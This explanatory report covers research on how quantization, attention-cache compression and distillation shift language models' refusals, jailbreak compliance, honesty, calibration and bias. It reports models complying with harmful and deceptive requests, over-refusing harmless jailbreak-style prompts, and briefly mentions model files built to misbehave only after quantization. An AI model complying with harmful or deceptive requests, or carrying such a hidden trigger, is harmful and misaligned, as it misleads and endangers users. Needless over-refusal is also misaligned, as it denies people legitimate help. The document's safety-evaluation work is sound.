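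With a free start, the original Llama-3.2-3B complied with 45.0% of the jailbreak prompts and the 4-bit version with 34.8%, a shift of −10.3 points (95% interval −14.0 to −6.2). Its behaviour with a forced start did not change. Quantization made no clear difference to Qwen2.5-3B's replies to the jailbreak prompts, but with a forced start, the rate at which it continued into harmful content rose from 18.0% to 24.2%. Qwen3-4B showed no significant shift in either setting.

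Qwen's shift may be larger than those figures. Kaya also labelled some of the replies by hand, without knowing which build had produced them, and estimated a shift of 19.4 points from those labels, instead of 6.2. The gap probably comes from the limit of 128 tokens per reply. Kaya counted a reply as harmful if it had clearly begun to help before being cut off, while the judge usually required the harmful content itself. But the interval around the higher estimate runs from 6 to 33 points, and Kaya was the only labeller.

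Kaya concedes that a forced start is not a realistic attack on a downloaded model, because anyone who holds the weights can remove the safety training directly. Even without a forced start, however, Qwen2.5-3B complied with harmful requests slightly more often, in 4.3% of cases instead of 1.6%.

Llama's apparent improvement in safety seems to come mostly from refusing more of everything that looks like a jailbreak, rather than from being better at picking out harmful requests. On harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, the 4-bit build refused 15.2% of the time and the original 9.5%. Gupta and Tanwisuth's two measures, d′ for telling harmful requests from harmless ones and c for the bias against refusing, help separate these effects. If every jailbreak that Llama did not fulfil counts as a refusal, d′ barely changes, from 1.44 to 1.42, while c falls from 0.59 to 0.32. This calculation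 is rough because the judge applied different instructions to the two sets of prompts.

### The pattern of the error, not its size

The opposite signs have two possible explanations. Any disturbance of the weights might push Llama towards refusing and Qwen towards complying, or the result might depend on which weights the rounding moved up and which it moved down. To distinguish between these, Kaya disturbed the weights as much as 4-bit rounding does, but in other patterns.

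Let W be the original weights and E the rounding error, meaning the 4-bit weights minus the original ones. The modified models have weights

W + aE.

Setting a = 1 reproduces the real 4-bit build, a = −1 reverses the error's sign, a = ½ halves the error and a = 2 doubles it. In the earlier example, where W is 0.12 and E is −0.02, the weights in these builds are 0.10, 0.14, 0.11 and 0.08, respectively. Kaya also made three builds with the errors shuffled within each group, so that each weight got another weight's error, and three with the errors replaced by random numbers of the same overall size.

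| Error added to the original weights | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start: shift in harmful replies (points) | Llama-3.2-3B, free start: shift in compliance (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Half the real error | +2.7 | −5.8 |
| Real error | +4.8 | −10.7 |
| Twice the real error | +10.7 | −17.8 |
| Mirrored error | −3.0 | +3.7 |
| Shuffled errors, three builds | +2.7, −1.8, +0.9 | −7.3, −1.0, −6.0 |
| Random errors, three builds | +2.0, +1.1, −2.5 | +6.5, +0.3, +0.8 |

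Shuffled and random errors of the same size moved Qwen in both directions, by +0.4 points on average, so not every disturbance of this size pushes it towards complying. For Llama, the average was −1.1 points. The mirrored errors pushed each model in the opposite direction from the real ones, and the effect grew almost in proportion to a. One would expect these results if the direction depended on the specific pattern of rounding errors and not only on their size.

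The evidence is clearer for Qwen than for Llama. Llama's three shuffled builds shifted by an average of −4.8 points, nearly half the real build's shift, and Kaya estimates that up to a third of the real shift does not reverse when the error is reversed. Neither mirrored build differed significantly from its original, although each differed clearly from the real 4-bit build. The sample is also small, with only six shuffled or random builds per model.

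Comparing compression methods leads to the same conclusion. AWQ, which stores weights at the same 4.5 bits as Kaya's main build, reproduced Qwen's shift (+4.8 points) but not Llama's (+1.0). GPTQ lowered Llama's compliance by 5.2 points, and Kaya discarded the GPTQ build of Qwen because it was broken. Q4_K_M did not measurably shift either model. Its 5 bits per weight do not explain this, because another 5-bit build of Qwen, which used plain rounding in groups of 32, still shifted by 4.1 points.

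Bits per weight and the usual check on how well a model still predicts text are therefore both poor guides to refusals. MXFP4, a 4.25-bit format, damaged text prediction the most in all three models but did not change Qwen's forced-start behaviour. The half-size error in Llama barely affected prediction but already cut compliance by 5.8 points.

Measuring a model's internal activity does not yet reliably show whether quantization has changed its refusals either. Researchers can find a direction in this activity that tracks whether the model will refuse. In both of Kaya's affected models, 4-bit rounding moved the activity along this direction as expected, but it also did so in builds and settings where behaviour stayed the same. Kadadekar found that the direction was almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ build examined, including those that had lost most of their refusals. Neurons that respond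 to harmful requests had 1.39 times as much rounding error as others, but this was equally true in builds where quantization had not harmed refusals.

### Why the audits disagree

*The Joint Effect of Quantization and Sampling Temperature on LLM Safety Alignment* (Prasad and Pal, 2026) reports the most reassuring results. It tested nine models at 16 bits, at 8 bits with GPTQ and at 4 bits with AWQ, each at six temperatures between 0 and 1. A panel of six models judged about 322,000 responses from 161 configurations. At 4 bits, attacks succeeded no more often than before quantization in seven of the nine models. The clear exception was SmolLM3-3B, which had the weakest safety to begin with and whose attack success rate rose from 18.5% to 36.0%.

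Kadadekar found AWQ to be among the worst methods, but here it mostly did no harm. Kaya also cites an audit of 66 quantized variants in which no method was consistently the safest. The results differ partly because the studies used different models. A model that refuses by a wide margin can keep refusing despite quantization errors that would make a model with a narrower margin comply. This would fit both the SmolLM3-3B result and the very large losses in Kadadekar's 1-billion-weight Llama.

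The results conflict even for a single model. Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds of Llama-3.2-3B refused 21 to 23 percentage points less often than the original. In Kaya's study, the AWQ build of the same model showed no measurable change, and the GPTQ build complied less often than the original. The prompts may explain some of this conflict, since Kadadekar used plain harmful requests and Kaya tested these builds on jailbreaks. The original model complied with only 6.4% of the plain harmful requests in Kaya's set, so quantization could lower the refusal rate on such prompts far more than it could raise it. On jailbreaks, the original complied 45% of the time, so the refusal rate could change in either direction.

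The prompts probably don't fully explain the difference, because Kaya's main 4-bit build of Llama showed no loss of refusals on plain harmful requests either. The two studies also made their builds with different software. If the result depends on the exact pattern of rounding, two files labelled "Llama-3.2-3B, AWQ, 4-bit" can behave differently, and both audits can be correct about the files they tested.

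Comparing models under different sampling settings can exaggerate the effect of quantization. *Q-resafe* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original Llama-2-7B-Chat complied with 0.3% of harmful requests and a 4-bit AWQ copy with 42.4%. The second figure comes from a test that varied the sampling settings to weaken refusals. At the same settings, the original already complied with 25.1%, so AWQ added about 17 percentage points, not 42. At a temperature of 0.95, it added only about 7 (from 29.8% to 37.1%).

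Prasad and Pal consider temperature a larger risk than compression. At a temperature of 1, their measure of how often a model's decisions flip reached 53% for vulnerable models, even where the average attack success rate changed little. Compression and high temperature did not systematically worsen each other's effects. Comparisons between countries therefore need the same sampling settings, because the effect of a reseller's default temperature could be mistaken for an effect of compression, or hide one.

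The data used during compression also matter. Some methods, such as AQLM, retrain the model a little while compressing it. Chen and colleagues tried AQLM on Llama-2-7B-Chat with just ten training examples. Attacks on the resulting 4-bit model succeeded 18.5% of the time when the examples were harmless and 77.4% of the time when they were harmful. Few hosts would use harmful examples on purpose, but a host that retrains on unfiltered local text while compressing could include some by accident.

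These differences are all unintended, but Kaya notes that a person can also deliberately build a model file that behaves well at full precision and misbehaves only once someone quantizes it.

### Larger models and the attention cache

Kadadekar's largest models and the two in *Q-resafe* have about 7 billion weights, and Kaya's have 3 to 4 billion. People run models of this size on laptops and phones, but the models behind a national chatbot service are often ten or a hundred times larger. Kadadekar warns against applying the results to models of 13 or 70 billion weights or to the most advanced systems. The results also don't establish anything about gpt-oss-120b or Kimi K2 Thinking, whose developers trained them with low precision in place. Kaya did not test models trained this way.

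Some evidence on larger models comes from compressing the attention cache, or KV cache, rather than the weights. The cache stores a conversation's keys and values, two sets of numbers for each token that the model would otherwise have to recompute for every new token. In long conversations, it can take up more memory than anything else. Hosts can compress it while leaving the weights at 16 bits, so a host could truthfully advertise 16-bit weights and still serve a variant of the model.

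Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou (2026), in *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization*, compressed the caches of 11 models, including Yi-1.5-34B, Mixtral-8x7B (46.7 billion weights) and Qwen-2.5-72B. They measured

flip rate = refusals that turned into compliance ÷ all refusals by the original.

The flip rate counts refusals the model lost but not those it gained, so a small flip rate does not prove that the overall refusal rate fell, though a large one is strong evidence that it did.

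With a 4-bit cache, Qwen-2.5-7B lost 90.3% of its refusals, Mistral-7B lost 15.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost only 0.8%. Gemma-2-9B lost 0.8% at 3 bits but 91.8% at 2 bits. Because refusals can drop this suddenly, a test at one precision is a poor guide to refusals at the next one down. Qwen's loss would be obvious to the host because the model also became much worse at predicting ordinary text. Mistral's loss would be less obvious, since its perplexity, a standard measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose by just 3%.

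Larger models tolerated cache compression somewhat better, but size did not fully protect their refusals. Mistral-Small, with 24 billion weights, kept its refusals with a 4-bit cache, while the smaller Mistral-7B did not. But Mixtral lost 10.2% of its refusals at 4 bits and 93.1% at 2 bits, and Qwen-2.5-72B lost 98.4% at 2 bits. It is uncertain whether larger models also tolerate weight compression better, because it introduces errors at a different place in the calculation.

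At very low precision, the models could also lose the ability to tell safe requests from unsafe ones. With a 2-bit cache, Yi-1.5-9B refused 85.2% of safe prompts, up from 2.0%, and complied with more than half of the unsafe prompts it had previously refused.

Quantizing to 8 bits doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its refusals either. Xu and colleagues served Qwen-2.5-7B with vLLM, a popular program for running models on servers, using its 8-bit floating-point options for the cache. The less precise option turned 30.3% of refusals into compliance, and the more precise one turned 7.1%. In a simulation, evenly spaced 8-bit values turned only 0.2%. Floating-point formats use some of their bits to cover a wide range of sizes, which leaves fewer for precision.

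Their explanation for the differences between models resembles the example of the group with one large weight. The cache has many channels, each holding one kind of number, and a few channels have a far wider range than the rest. If all channels share one step size, the widest ones determine it and the narrow ones lose most of their detail. In Gemma-2-9B, the information behind refusals sits in narrow channels. In Qwen-2.5-7B, some of it overlaps with the wide channels, and most of the damage comes from the model's first layers. Compressing only the first layer's cache to 3 bits turned 68.8% of the model's refusals into compliance.

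### Repairs and what they cost

The simplest remedy is to compress the model less. Kaya recommends 8 bits for the weights where memory allows, because no 8-bit build in that study shifted a rate significantly. Using 8 bits gives up much of the saving that led the host to compress the model, so researchers have looked for ways to restore the refusals while keeping 4 bits.

One remedy is to protect critical weights. Chen and colleagues estimated how strongly each weight affects a model's answers to a set of prompts, then kept the most important weights at 16 bits and rounded the others to 4. At the sampling setting where AWQ had raised the success rate of attacks on Llama-2-7B-Chat from 25.1% to 42.4%, the rate with protected weights was 25.0%. For Gemma-7B, protection lowered the rate from 17.9% to 11.1%, compared with 10.4% for the original model. General usefulness stayed about the same.

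Protecting the critical weights could take a lot of memory. The usual setting in *Q-resafe* treats 60% of the weights as critical. If the protection test used the same setting, the file would average 0.6 × 16 + 0.4 × 4 = 11.2 bits per weight, which is more than an ordinary 8-bit build needs.

The full Q-resafe method keeps the whole model at low precision and retrains it instead. The researchers give the same prompts to the original and to the compressed copy. They then train the copy to prefer the original's answers to its own, and they update only the weights they have identified as critical. For a 4-bit Llama-2-7B-Chat, the result depended on how many weights they updated:

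| Share of weights updated | Successful attacks | GPU hours | Usefulness (MT-Bench, out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 42.2% | – | 6.4 |
| 20% | 13.9% | 0.5 | 6.6 |
| 40% | 5.5% | 0.8 | 6.8 |
| 60% | 1.8% | 1.2 | 7.1 |
| 100% | 1.6% | 2.1 | 7.3 |

Updating 60% of the weights gave almost the full benefit in a little over half the computing time. In a separate comparison, standard preference training and Q-resafe both reduced successful attacks to 2.4%, but preference training took 3.8 GPU hours and Q-resafe took 1.2. Ordinary fine-tuning took 3.4 GPU hours, and 26.9% of attacks still succeeded. The repair was less complete at 2 bits, where 12.4% of attacks still succeeded.

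An hour or two of computing is a small burden for a host, though a model with hundreds of billions of weights would need far more. Over-refusal is a larger doubt, because the safety score counts successful attacks, and a model that had only become more reluctant to answer would score well. Severe over-refusal is unlikely given the usefulness scores, but they would probably miss a rise of a few points in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous, which is the kind of change Kaya found in Llama.

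In *Unveiling AI Safety in Fine-tuning Quantized Model*, Le proposes adjusting the compressed weights so that they return to the patterns associated with safe behaviour.

The host can repair the attention cache without any training. Xu and colleagues choose between two fixes using a diagnosis that takes about 35 minutes on one GPU. For models like Gemma-2-9B, each group of 64 channels gets its own step size. With a 2-bit cache, this cut Gemma's flip rate from 91.8% to 2.7% and made the cache about 3% larger. For models like Qwen-2.5-7B, the most sensitive layers stay at 16 bits. Doing this for the first two layers cut Qwen's flip rate at 4 bits from 90.3% to 1.9% and used 7% more cache memory.

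Other models benefited less or needed more memory. Mistral-7B's flip rate fell only from 15.2% to 7.3%, and Phi-3.5-mini needed so many protected layers that its cache grew by 47%. Protecting more layers did not always help. Keeping the first four layers of Qwen at 16 bits worked worse than keeping the first two, apparently because of how the 16-bit and 4-bit layers interact where they meet.

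## How quantization changes honesty and bias

Rounding a model's weights could lead it to state more falsehoods, misjudge its own certainty or repeat stereotypes, and testing whether it refuses harmful requests wouldn't detect any of this. Tests of honesty and bias often give conflicting results, even for the same compressed model, because they measure different things.

### Four parts of honesty

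Suppose a user asks whether Sydney is the capital of Australia. The right answer is no, but a model can fail in several ways. It may lack the information, or have it and still answer yes. It may answer correctly but with far too little confidence. Or it may answer correctly but write a leaflet calling Sydney the capital when another user asks for one to fool tourists. Quantization could cause one of these failures without the others, so researchers test for them separately.

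| Property | Common test |
|---|---|
| Knowing the truth | A probe, meaning a simple classifier that tries to tell true statements from false ones using only the model's internal activity |
| Saying it | True-or-false statements, or TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that tempt a model to repeat common falsehoods |
| Fitting confidence | Calibration error, the gap between how confident a model is and how often it is right |
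| Declining to deceive | DeceptionBench, a set of requests for deceptive answers, with a judge model to label the replies |

### Knowing and saying

In *Quantized but Deceptive?*, Fu, Long and colleagues (2025) tested the first two properties on models with 7 to 72 billion weights. They asked each model to label simple factual statements as true or false. Most models did nearly as well after quantization to 4 bits. Llama-3.1-8B got 97.2% of plain statements right at 16 bits, 95.1% with AWQ and 96.8% with GPTQ. There were exceptions, such as Qwen2.5-14B, which fell from 91.8% to 73.7% with AWQ on statements joining two claims with "and", though it scored 93.4% with GPTQ.

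At 2 bits the results varied much more. On statements containing "not", the original Llama-3.1-8B scored 93.2%, while one 2-bit build scored 92.0% and another 49.4%, about the same as guessing. A 2-bit build of the larger Llama-3-70B scored 94.4%, compared with 97.0% for the original.

Fu and colleagues then trained probes on the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, using statements on five topics and testing on a sixth. In the model's upper layers, the probes were almost always right for both the original and the 4-bit build. They remained accurate when the prompt told the model to lie, though such prompts often made models give false answers. The 4-bit model therefore still contained the information it needed to answer correctly when it gave false answers.

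This is weak evidence that quantization makes models deceptive, because the unquantized models behaved the same way when told to lie. A successful probe also doesn't prove that the model uses the information the probe detects when it answers.

On TruthfulQA, the damage depends on whether the model picks an answer or writes one:

| Build of Llama-3.1-8B | Picks the correct answer | Written answers: truthful | Written answers: informative |
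|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 16 bits | 38.6% | 60.1% | 27.5% |
| AWQ, 4 bits | 36.5% | 59.6% | 23.3% |
| GPTQ, 4 bits | 36.3% | 59.2% | 23.7% |
| AQLM, 2 bits, first build | 31.9% | 59.7% | 44.2% |
| AQLM, 2 bits, second build | 30.6% | 56.2% | 29.1% |

The first 2-bit build lost almost 7 points when it had to choose answers from a list but less than half a point when it wrote its own. The written test counts "I have no comment" as fully truthful, so it also needs a score for how informative the answers are.

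DoLa, a method that contrasts the predictions of a model's later and earlier layers as it generates text, recovered some of the loss without retraining. It raised the AWQ build's share of truthful answers from 59.6% to 60.8%, slightly above that of the original model without DoLa.

Fu and colleagues left subtler prompts for future work, such as telling the model that some people believe a false claim and asking what it thinks. Such prompts come close to testing sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. There seems to be no published measurement of how quantization changes sycophancy. This gap matters because ordinary users mention their own mistaken beliefs far more often than they order a chatbot to lie.

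### Requests to deceive

*Jagged Robustness* (Agnihotri, Xu and Vath, 2026) compared the original Qwen3-4B with three compressed builds. Compressing the model to 4 bits with a plain method (INT4) barely changed its TruthfulQA score, which went from 51.5% to 51.9%. The researchers only calculated the probability the model assigned to each listed answer, and did not have it write any answers itself.

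They also had the model reply to 300 DeceptionBench requests, and a judge model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, decided whether each reply went along with the deception. The share that did rose from 42.7% to 53.7%. A host that checked honesty only with TruthfulQA would have missed this increase.

With 300 prompts, some difference could arise by chance. For two separate samples of n prompts with rates p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the difference is

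SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n].

The standard error of the difference here is √[(0.427 × 0.573 + 0.537 × 0.463) ÷ 300], or about 4.1 points. The 11-point rise is 2.7 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large less than 1% of the time. On SORRY-Bench, a set of unsafe requests, the model fulfilled 19.0% of requests, up from 14.7%. The standard error is about 3.0 points, so this rise is 1.4 standard errors and could easily be noise.

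Even the result for deception is less certain than it looks, because the researchers made 12 comparisons by running four written tests on each of three compressed builds. The chance that at least one comparison would reach 2.7 standard errors by luck is roughly 8%. However, both builds answered the same prompts, so a paired test might be more sensitive.

The rise may also be specific to the plain method. Compliance with deceptive requests rose by only 2.7 points in the 4-bit AWQ build and 4.3 points in the 8-bit build, and neither change is distinguishable from chance.

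Agnihotri and colleagues suggest that performance on deception worsened more because the requests in DeceptionBench are subtler and sometimes morally grey. Another possible reason is that the original model already complied with 43% of them, and a small error could probably reverse many of its refusals because they were narrow.

Their results for the smaller Qwen3-1.7B show that a multiple-choice score can be misleading. At 4 bits, the model's TruthfulQA score rose from 45.9% to 48.8%, but its written output got much worse. Its success rate on coding problems fell from 41.5% to 9.2%, and the share of its SORRY-Bench replies that were largely repetition rose from 3% to 42%. The judge also rated more unsafe requests as fulfilled, up from 56.7% to 77.6%, but it is unclear how many of those replies contained anything harmful.

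### Fitting confidence

When a well-calibrated model gives answers a probability of 80%, for example, about 80% of them are right. Quantization can disrupt calibration without changing any answers. If the original model splits its probability 51 to 49 between two options and the quantized copy splits it 95 to 5, both pick the same option. But software that passes uncertain cases to a human would no longer pass this one on.

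*When Quantization Affects Confidence of Large Language Models?* (2024) found that 4-bit GPTQ lowered models' confidence in correct answers and increased calibration error, especially where the original model was already unsure. Later results are less consistent. In *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs*, Singh and Sajjad (2025) found that lower precision tended to improve calibration in Mistral-7B and to worsen it or leave it unchanged in two Qwen models. They judged the effects minor overall, though 4-bit quantization lowered Llama-2-7B's average confidence by 13% on one task, detecting toxic comments.

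Yang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Target-Aware Calibration Data Selection for Preserving Uncertainty in Quantized Language Models*, tested eight models quantized to 4 bits, each with up to 8 billion weights, on nine benchmarks. Calibration error rose in 58% to 67% of the 72 combinations of model and benchmark, depending on the compression method. If quantization had no effect, the figure would be about 50%, so quantization tended to worsen calibration, but with many exceptions. Accuracy fell more often, in 76% to 85% of combinations.

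Quantization had a clearer effect on whether models answered a question or abstained. Yang and colleagues tested this with SQuAD 2.0, in which some questions have no answer in the supplied passage. When GPTQ used ordinary Wikipedia prose as its sample text, the share of questions that a model treated as answerable changed by 23 percentage points on average. The compressed models made the same choice as their originals only 74% of the time.

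The researchers then replaced three quarters of the sample text with questions on which the original model was unsure. The average movement fell to 10 points and agreement rose to 85%. But this mixture gave worse results on ordinary multiple-choice questions than replacing less of the text did, so a host would have to choose which behaviour to protect.

Conclusions about how quantization affects a model's confidence can also depend on the formula used to measure it. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, Cacioli (2026) asked Llama-3-8B the same 3,000 trivia questions at 16 bits and at about 5 bits (Q5_K_M). One measure, AUROC₂, is the probability that the model is more confident in a randomly chosen right answer than in a wrong one. On this measure, the four subject areas ranked in the same order at both precisions, with arts first and science last.

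A second measure, the M-ratio, divides a score for how well confidence tracks correctness by a score for performance on the questions. For arts it was 0.540 ÷ 0.891 = 0.61 at 5 bits and 0.862 ÷ 0.559 = 1.54 at 16 bits, so arts ranked last at 5 bits and first at 16 bits. The M-ratio is unstable when the divisor is small, as it was here, so AUROC₂ is probably the better guide. But results from four subjects in one model are weak evidence that either measure is reliable.

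### Bias that cancels out

Many bias tests report one score for a whole set of questions. *Investigating Social Bias Changes in Quantized Large Language Models* (Hua, Lotfi and Chen, 2026) looked at individual answers instead. It compared 10 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters against 50 quantized versions, using 13 sets of questions about social bias. Even where the total score showed no significant change, up to 21% of answers flipped between biased and unbiased.

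In an invented example, a tester asks 100 questions, half about short people and half about men, and counts the biased answers before and after quantization.

| Questions about | Biased before | Became unbiased | Became biased | Biased after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short people (50) | 15 | 8 | 2 | 9 |
| Men (50) | 15 | 2 | 8 | 21 |
| Total (100) | 30 | 10 | 10 | 30 |

The total stays at 30, so the shift is zero, although 20 answers have changed. The model has become less biased about short people and more biased about men.

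Hua and colleagues found this pattern in real models. Across the quantized versions of Qwen2.5-14B, biased answers about short people fell by 10.3% and those about men rose by 7%. The direction of the changes wasn't consistent across models, so a regulator couldn't use the results from one model to predict which groups would face more bias from another.

The 21% figure comes from a set of multi-turn conversations labelled by a safety classifier, LLaMA Guard 3. When the researchers checked this classifier by hand on three other datasets, only 64% of the changes it reported were real. Two multiple-choice datasets that needed no classifier, including the widely used BBQ, gave 13% to 14%, which is a safer estimate.

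Most flips happened where the original model's uncertainty was high. Answers with high uncertainty flipped 10% to 20% of the time, while those with low uncertainty flipped less than 2% on most datasets. When the researchers trained a model to be less certain before compressing it, more of its answers flipped. Refusals made by a narrow margin also seem more likely to flip.

About 2% of total bias scores changed significantly at 8 bits, compared with 9% to 13% for the 4-bit methods. Larger models were not consistently more stable.

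### New stereotypes at 3 bits

In *Quantization Undoes Alignment*, Rath and Maliakkal (2026) found that flips no longer cancel out at lower precision, so quantization changes how much bias there is as well as who suffers from it. They gave three models 12,148 BBQ questions that lack the information needed for an answer, so the right choice is always "unknown". In a question of this kind, an old woman and a young woman might apply for a job, and the model is asked which one struggled with the computer test.

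Each model answered every question five times. The researchers counted the questions on which the original model never chose the stereotype but the compressed model chose it at least once.

| Model | 8 bits | 6 bits | 4 bits | 3 bits | Rise in perplexity at 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.5% | 1.3% | 3.4% | 21.1% | 83.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.9% | 0.9% | 5.6% | 17.7% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.1% | 0.3% | 2.2% | 6.0% | 27.5% |

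The largest jump comes between 4 and 3 bits. Perplexity is again a poor warning sign. It rose least in Mistral-7B, but that model began giving stereotyped answers to about three times as large a share of questions as Qwen did.

This count somewhat exaggerates the harm, because questions that start with no stereotyped answers can only get worse, and a second run of the original model might have produced a few such answers. The tiny 8-bit figures suggest that this noise is small. On questions where the original model had almost always chosen the stereotype, the 3-bit models chose it less often.

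Overall bias still increased. Across the three models, stereotyped answers rose from 17.5% at 16 bits to 24.2% at 3 bits, and "unknown" answers fell from 76.4% to 63.1%. Random guessing could explain part of the increase, since it would produce the stereotyped answer a third of the time. But at 3 bits Mistral-7B gave stereotyped answers more than a third of the time, which guessing can't explain. Rath and Maliakkal argue that compression weakens the trained habit of withholding judgement, so the model relies on associations from its earlier training.

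The example in *How Quantization Shapes Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) fits this explanation. When a 3-bit model had to work out who "she" referred to, its written reasoning linked the pronoun to a job stereotyped as female and, unlike the uncompressed model, it answered incorrectly.

### Stereotypes in written answers

*QuantiBias* (Ferrara, 2026) tested how models write about groups of people, which is a different task from choosing "unknown" from a list. Ferrara gave models the opening of an article that asserts a stereotype and asked them to continue writing. Two judge models, Claude and Gemini, labelled the responses. A response counted as a rebuttal if it challenged or corrected the stereotype or declined to continue.

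Ferrara also measured how many bits each file used, and two builds labelled "3-bit" averaged 4.0 and 4.3 bits per weight.

Claude judged that, at 16 bits, Qwen3.6-27B rebutted the stereotype in 85.6% of its answers and Gemma-4-31B in 63.4%. Down to 4.0 measured bits, these shares changed by −1.1 to +4.4 percentage points. At 2.8 bits and below, they fell sharply. The table includes Bonsai-27B, which its developer made by retraining Qwen3.6-27B to work at 1 bit.

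| Model | Measured bits per weight | Change in rebuttals (points) | Answers that only repeat the opening | Change in endorsements (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.79 | −24.8 | 26% | −0.1 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 2.27 | −53.7 | 53% | +0.3 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 2.22 | −27.6 | 6% at most | +16.9 |
| Bonsai-27B | 1.13 | −28.4 | 6% at most | +20.4 |

The two Qwen builds often stopped writing and repeated the prompt, which makes them less useful but not much more harmful. Gemma and Bonsai kept writing and endorsed the stereotype more often.

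Standard checks showed little of this. Bonsai still refused 98.8% of directly harmful requests. Gemma at 2.2 bits scored 100% on BBQ, slightly better than the original model, but it stopped correcting stereotypes in its own text. The Qwen build at 2.79 bits passed every refusal and multiple-choice check, although a quarter of its articles only copied the opening.

The result for Bonsai is more reliable than the one for Gemma. Endorsements rose 17.4 points for Bonsai by Gemini's labels, close to Claude's figure, but only 5.0 points for Gemma. Both judges also applied the rebuttal label too often. In a sample of 80 answers, the rebuttal rate was 76% by Claude's labels and 47% by a human's, so the changes in these rates are more reliable than the rates themselves.

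Ferrara's findings suggest that some of the flips at moderate precision matter little in practice. A second set of prompts, in eight languages, tested whether any of five answers to each prompt endorsed a stereotype. With Qwen's builds from 8.5 down to 5.2 bits, that result changed on 9% to 13% of prompts, about as much as it would with repeated sampling from an unchanged model.

The study tested no builds between 2.8 and 4.0 bits. Rath and Maliakkal's "3-bit" models were probably in that range, at about 3.5 bits including scaling data, and they had already become more biased. But those models were much smaller, so the point at which a 30-billion-weight model starts to change remains uncertain.

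### Large hosted models

As with refusals, none of these experiments tested a model as large as the ones national chatbot services often use. Larger models may be less affected by quantization. In Fu and colleagues' tests, the 70-billion-weight models lost much less accuracy at 2 bits than the 8-billion-weight one. But Hua and colleagues saw no steady benefit from size in models of up to 14 billion weights, so size alone is not a good reason to skip testing.

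Ferrara's study is the most relevant evidence for a host that serves 4-bit weights, and its results on stereotypes are fairly reassuring. But it covers only two model families and one family of compression methods, and finding no change of 3 points or more does not prove that the builds are equivalent. The study also does not address deception, and the only clear sign of harm in that area at 4 bits comes from a model with 4 billion weights.

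Bonsai shows that training a model at low precision does not always preserve its behaviour. OpenAI also trained gpt-oss-120b at low precision, but the 1 bit used in Bonsai is a far harsher limit than OpenAI's roughly 4 bits.

Many hosted models also reason before they answer. On the prompts in eight languages, reasoning cut the rate at which Qwen endorsed stereotypes by 9.5 to 15.1 percentage points in every build that Ferrara tested with and without reasoning. Even with reasoning on, heavy compression raised the rate from about 17% of answers at 4.3 bits and above to 22% at 2.8 bits.

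## What a distilled model keeps from its teacher

A distilled model, or student, gets its behaviour partly from the teacher whose outputs it was trained on and partly from the model it started as. Skill at mathematics passes to students readily, but refusals often don't, mainly because of what the training data contain.

### Two ways to learn from a teacher

A developer that holds the teacher's weights can train the student to match the teacher's probabilities. At each point in a text, let p(v) be the teacher's probability for the next token v, and q(v) the student's. Training reduces the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's:

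KL(p‖q) = Σ p(v) × ln[p(v) ÷ q(v)].

The sum runs over all possible tokens, and training averages it over every position in the text. It is zero only when both models give the same probabilities. Suppose that, after a harmful request, the teacher gives "I" (as in "I can't help") 70%, "Sure" 20% and "That" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 50% and 10%. The divergence is

0.7 × ln(0.7 ÷ 0.4) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 ÷ 0.5) + 0.1 × ln(1) = 0.39 − 0.18 + 0 = 0.21,

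and training pushes the student towards 70, 20 and 10.

The other method is ordinary fine-tuning on the teacher's written answers. At each position the loss is −ln q(w), where q(w) is the student's probability for the token w that the teacher wrote. If the teacher wrote "I" and the student gave it a probability of 0.4, the loss is −ln 0.4 = 0.92, and training pushes that probability towards 1. The student can't learn from this answer that the teacher would have begun with "Sure" one time in five. But the method needs only text, so anyone who can use a chatbot can apply it. DeepSeek trained its R1 students this way, on about 800,000 examples.

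### Why refusals go missing

A student model could be trained on a teacher's answers to 1,000 requests: 600 mathematics problems, 300 programming tasks and 100 questions about cooking and travel. Suppose teachers A and B answer all of these identically, but A refuses 95% of harmful requests and B refuses 5%. Both produce the same training set, and therefore the same student. The loss has no term for harmful requests, so training does not push the student towards A's refusals rather than B's.

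Training may still accidentally weaken or strengthen the student's existing refusals. If we replace 20 of the mathematics problems with harmful requests, teacher A writes about 19 refusals and teacher B writes one, so the two training sets now give the student different examples of how to handle such requests.

### Safety tests of the R1 students

DeepSeek released six models distilled from R1, built on Qwen and Llama models with 1.5 to 70 billion weights. DeepSeek's paper, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), reports that R1 gave unsafe answers in more than 20% of its tests without the company's external risk control and in around 10% with it. That control runs outside R1's weights, so distillation can't pass it on to the smaller models.

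R1 did better on CHiSafetyBench, a Chinese benchmark. The benchmark's refusal test measures how often a model declines risky questions, how often it also gives responsible guidance, and how often it answers harmfully. In *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts*, Zhang, Lei and colleagues (2025) tested the six students, the chat models they named as the students' starting points, and versions of the students they had repaired with about 50,000 examples. R1's scores come from *Safety Evaluation of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025).

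| Models | Declined | Responsible | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 67.6% | 67.2% | 0% |
| Six chat models, average | 60.7% | 55.6% | 5.6% |
| Six students, average | 59.4% | 50.7% | 3.1% |
| Six repaired students, average | 66.9% | 65.9% | 1.6% |

The students fell short of R1 on every measure. On average, they gave fewer responsible answers than the chat models, but also fewer harmful ones. The drop in responsible answers was larger than average for the 14-billion-parameter student, which answered responsibly 50.5% of the time, compared with 63.7% for the Qwen chat model of the same size. All six students were also worse than the chat models at recognising discriminatory content in multiple-choice questions.

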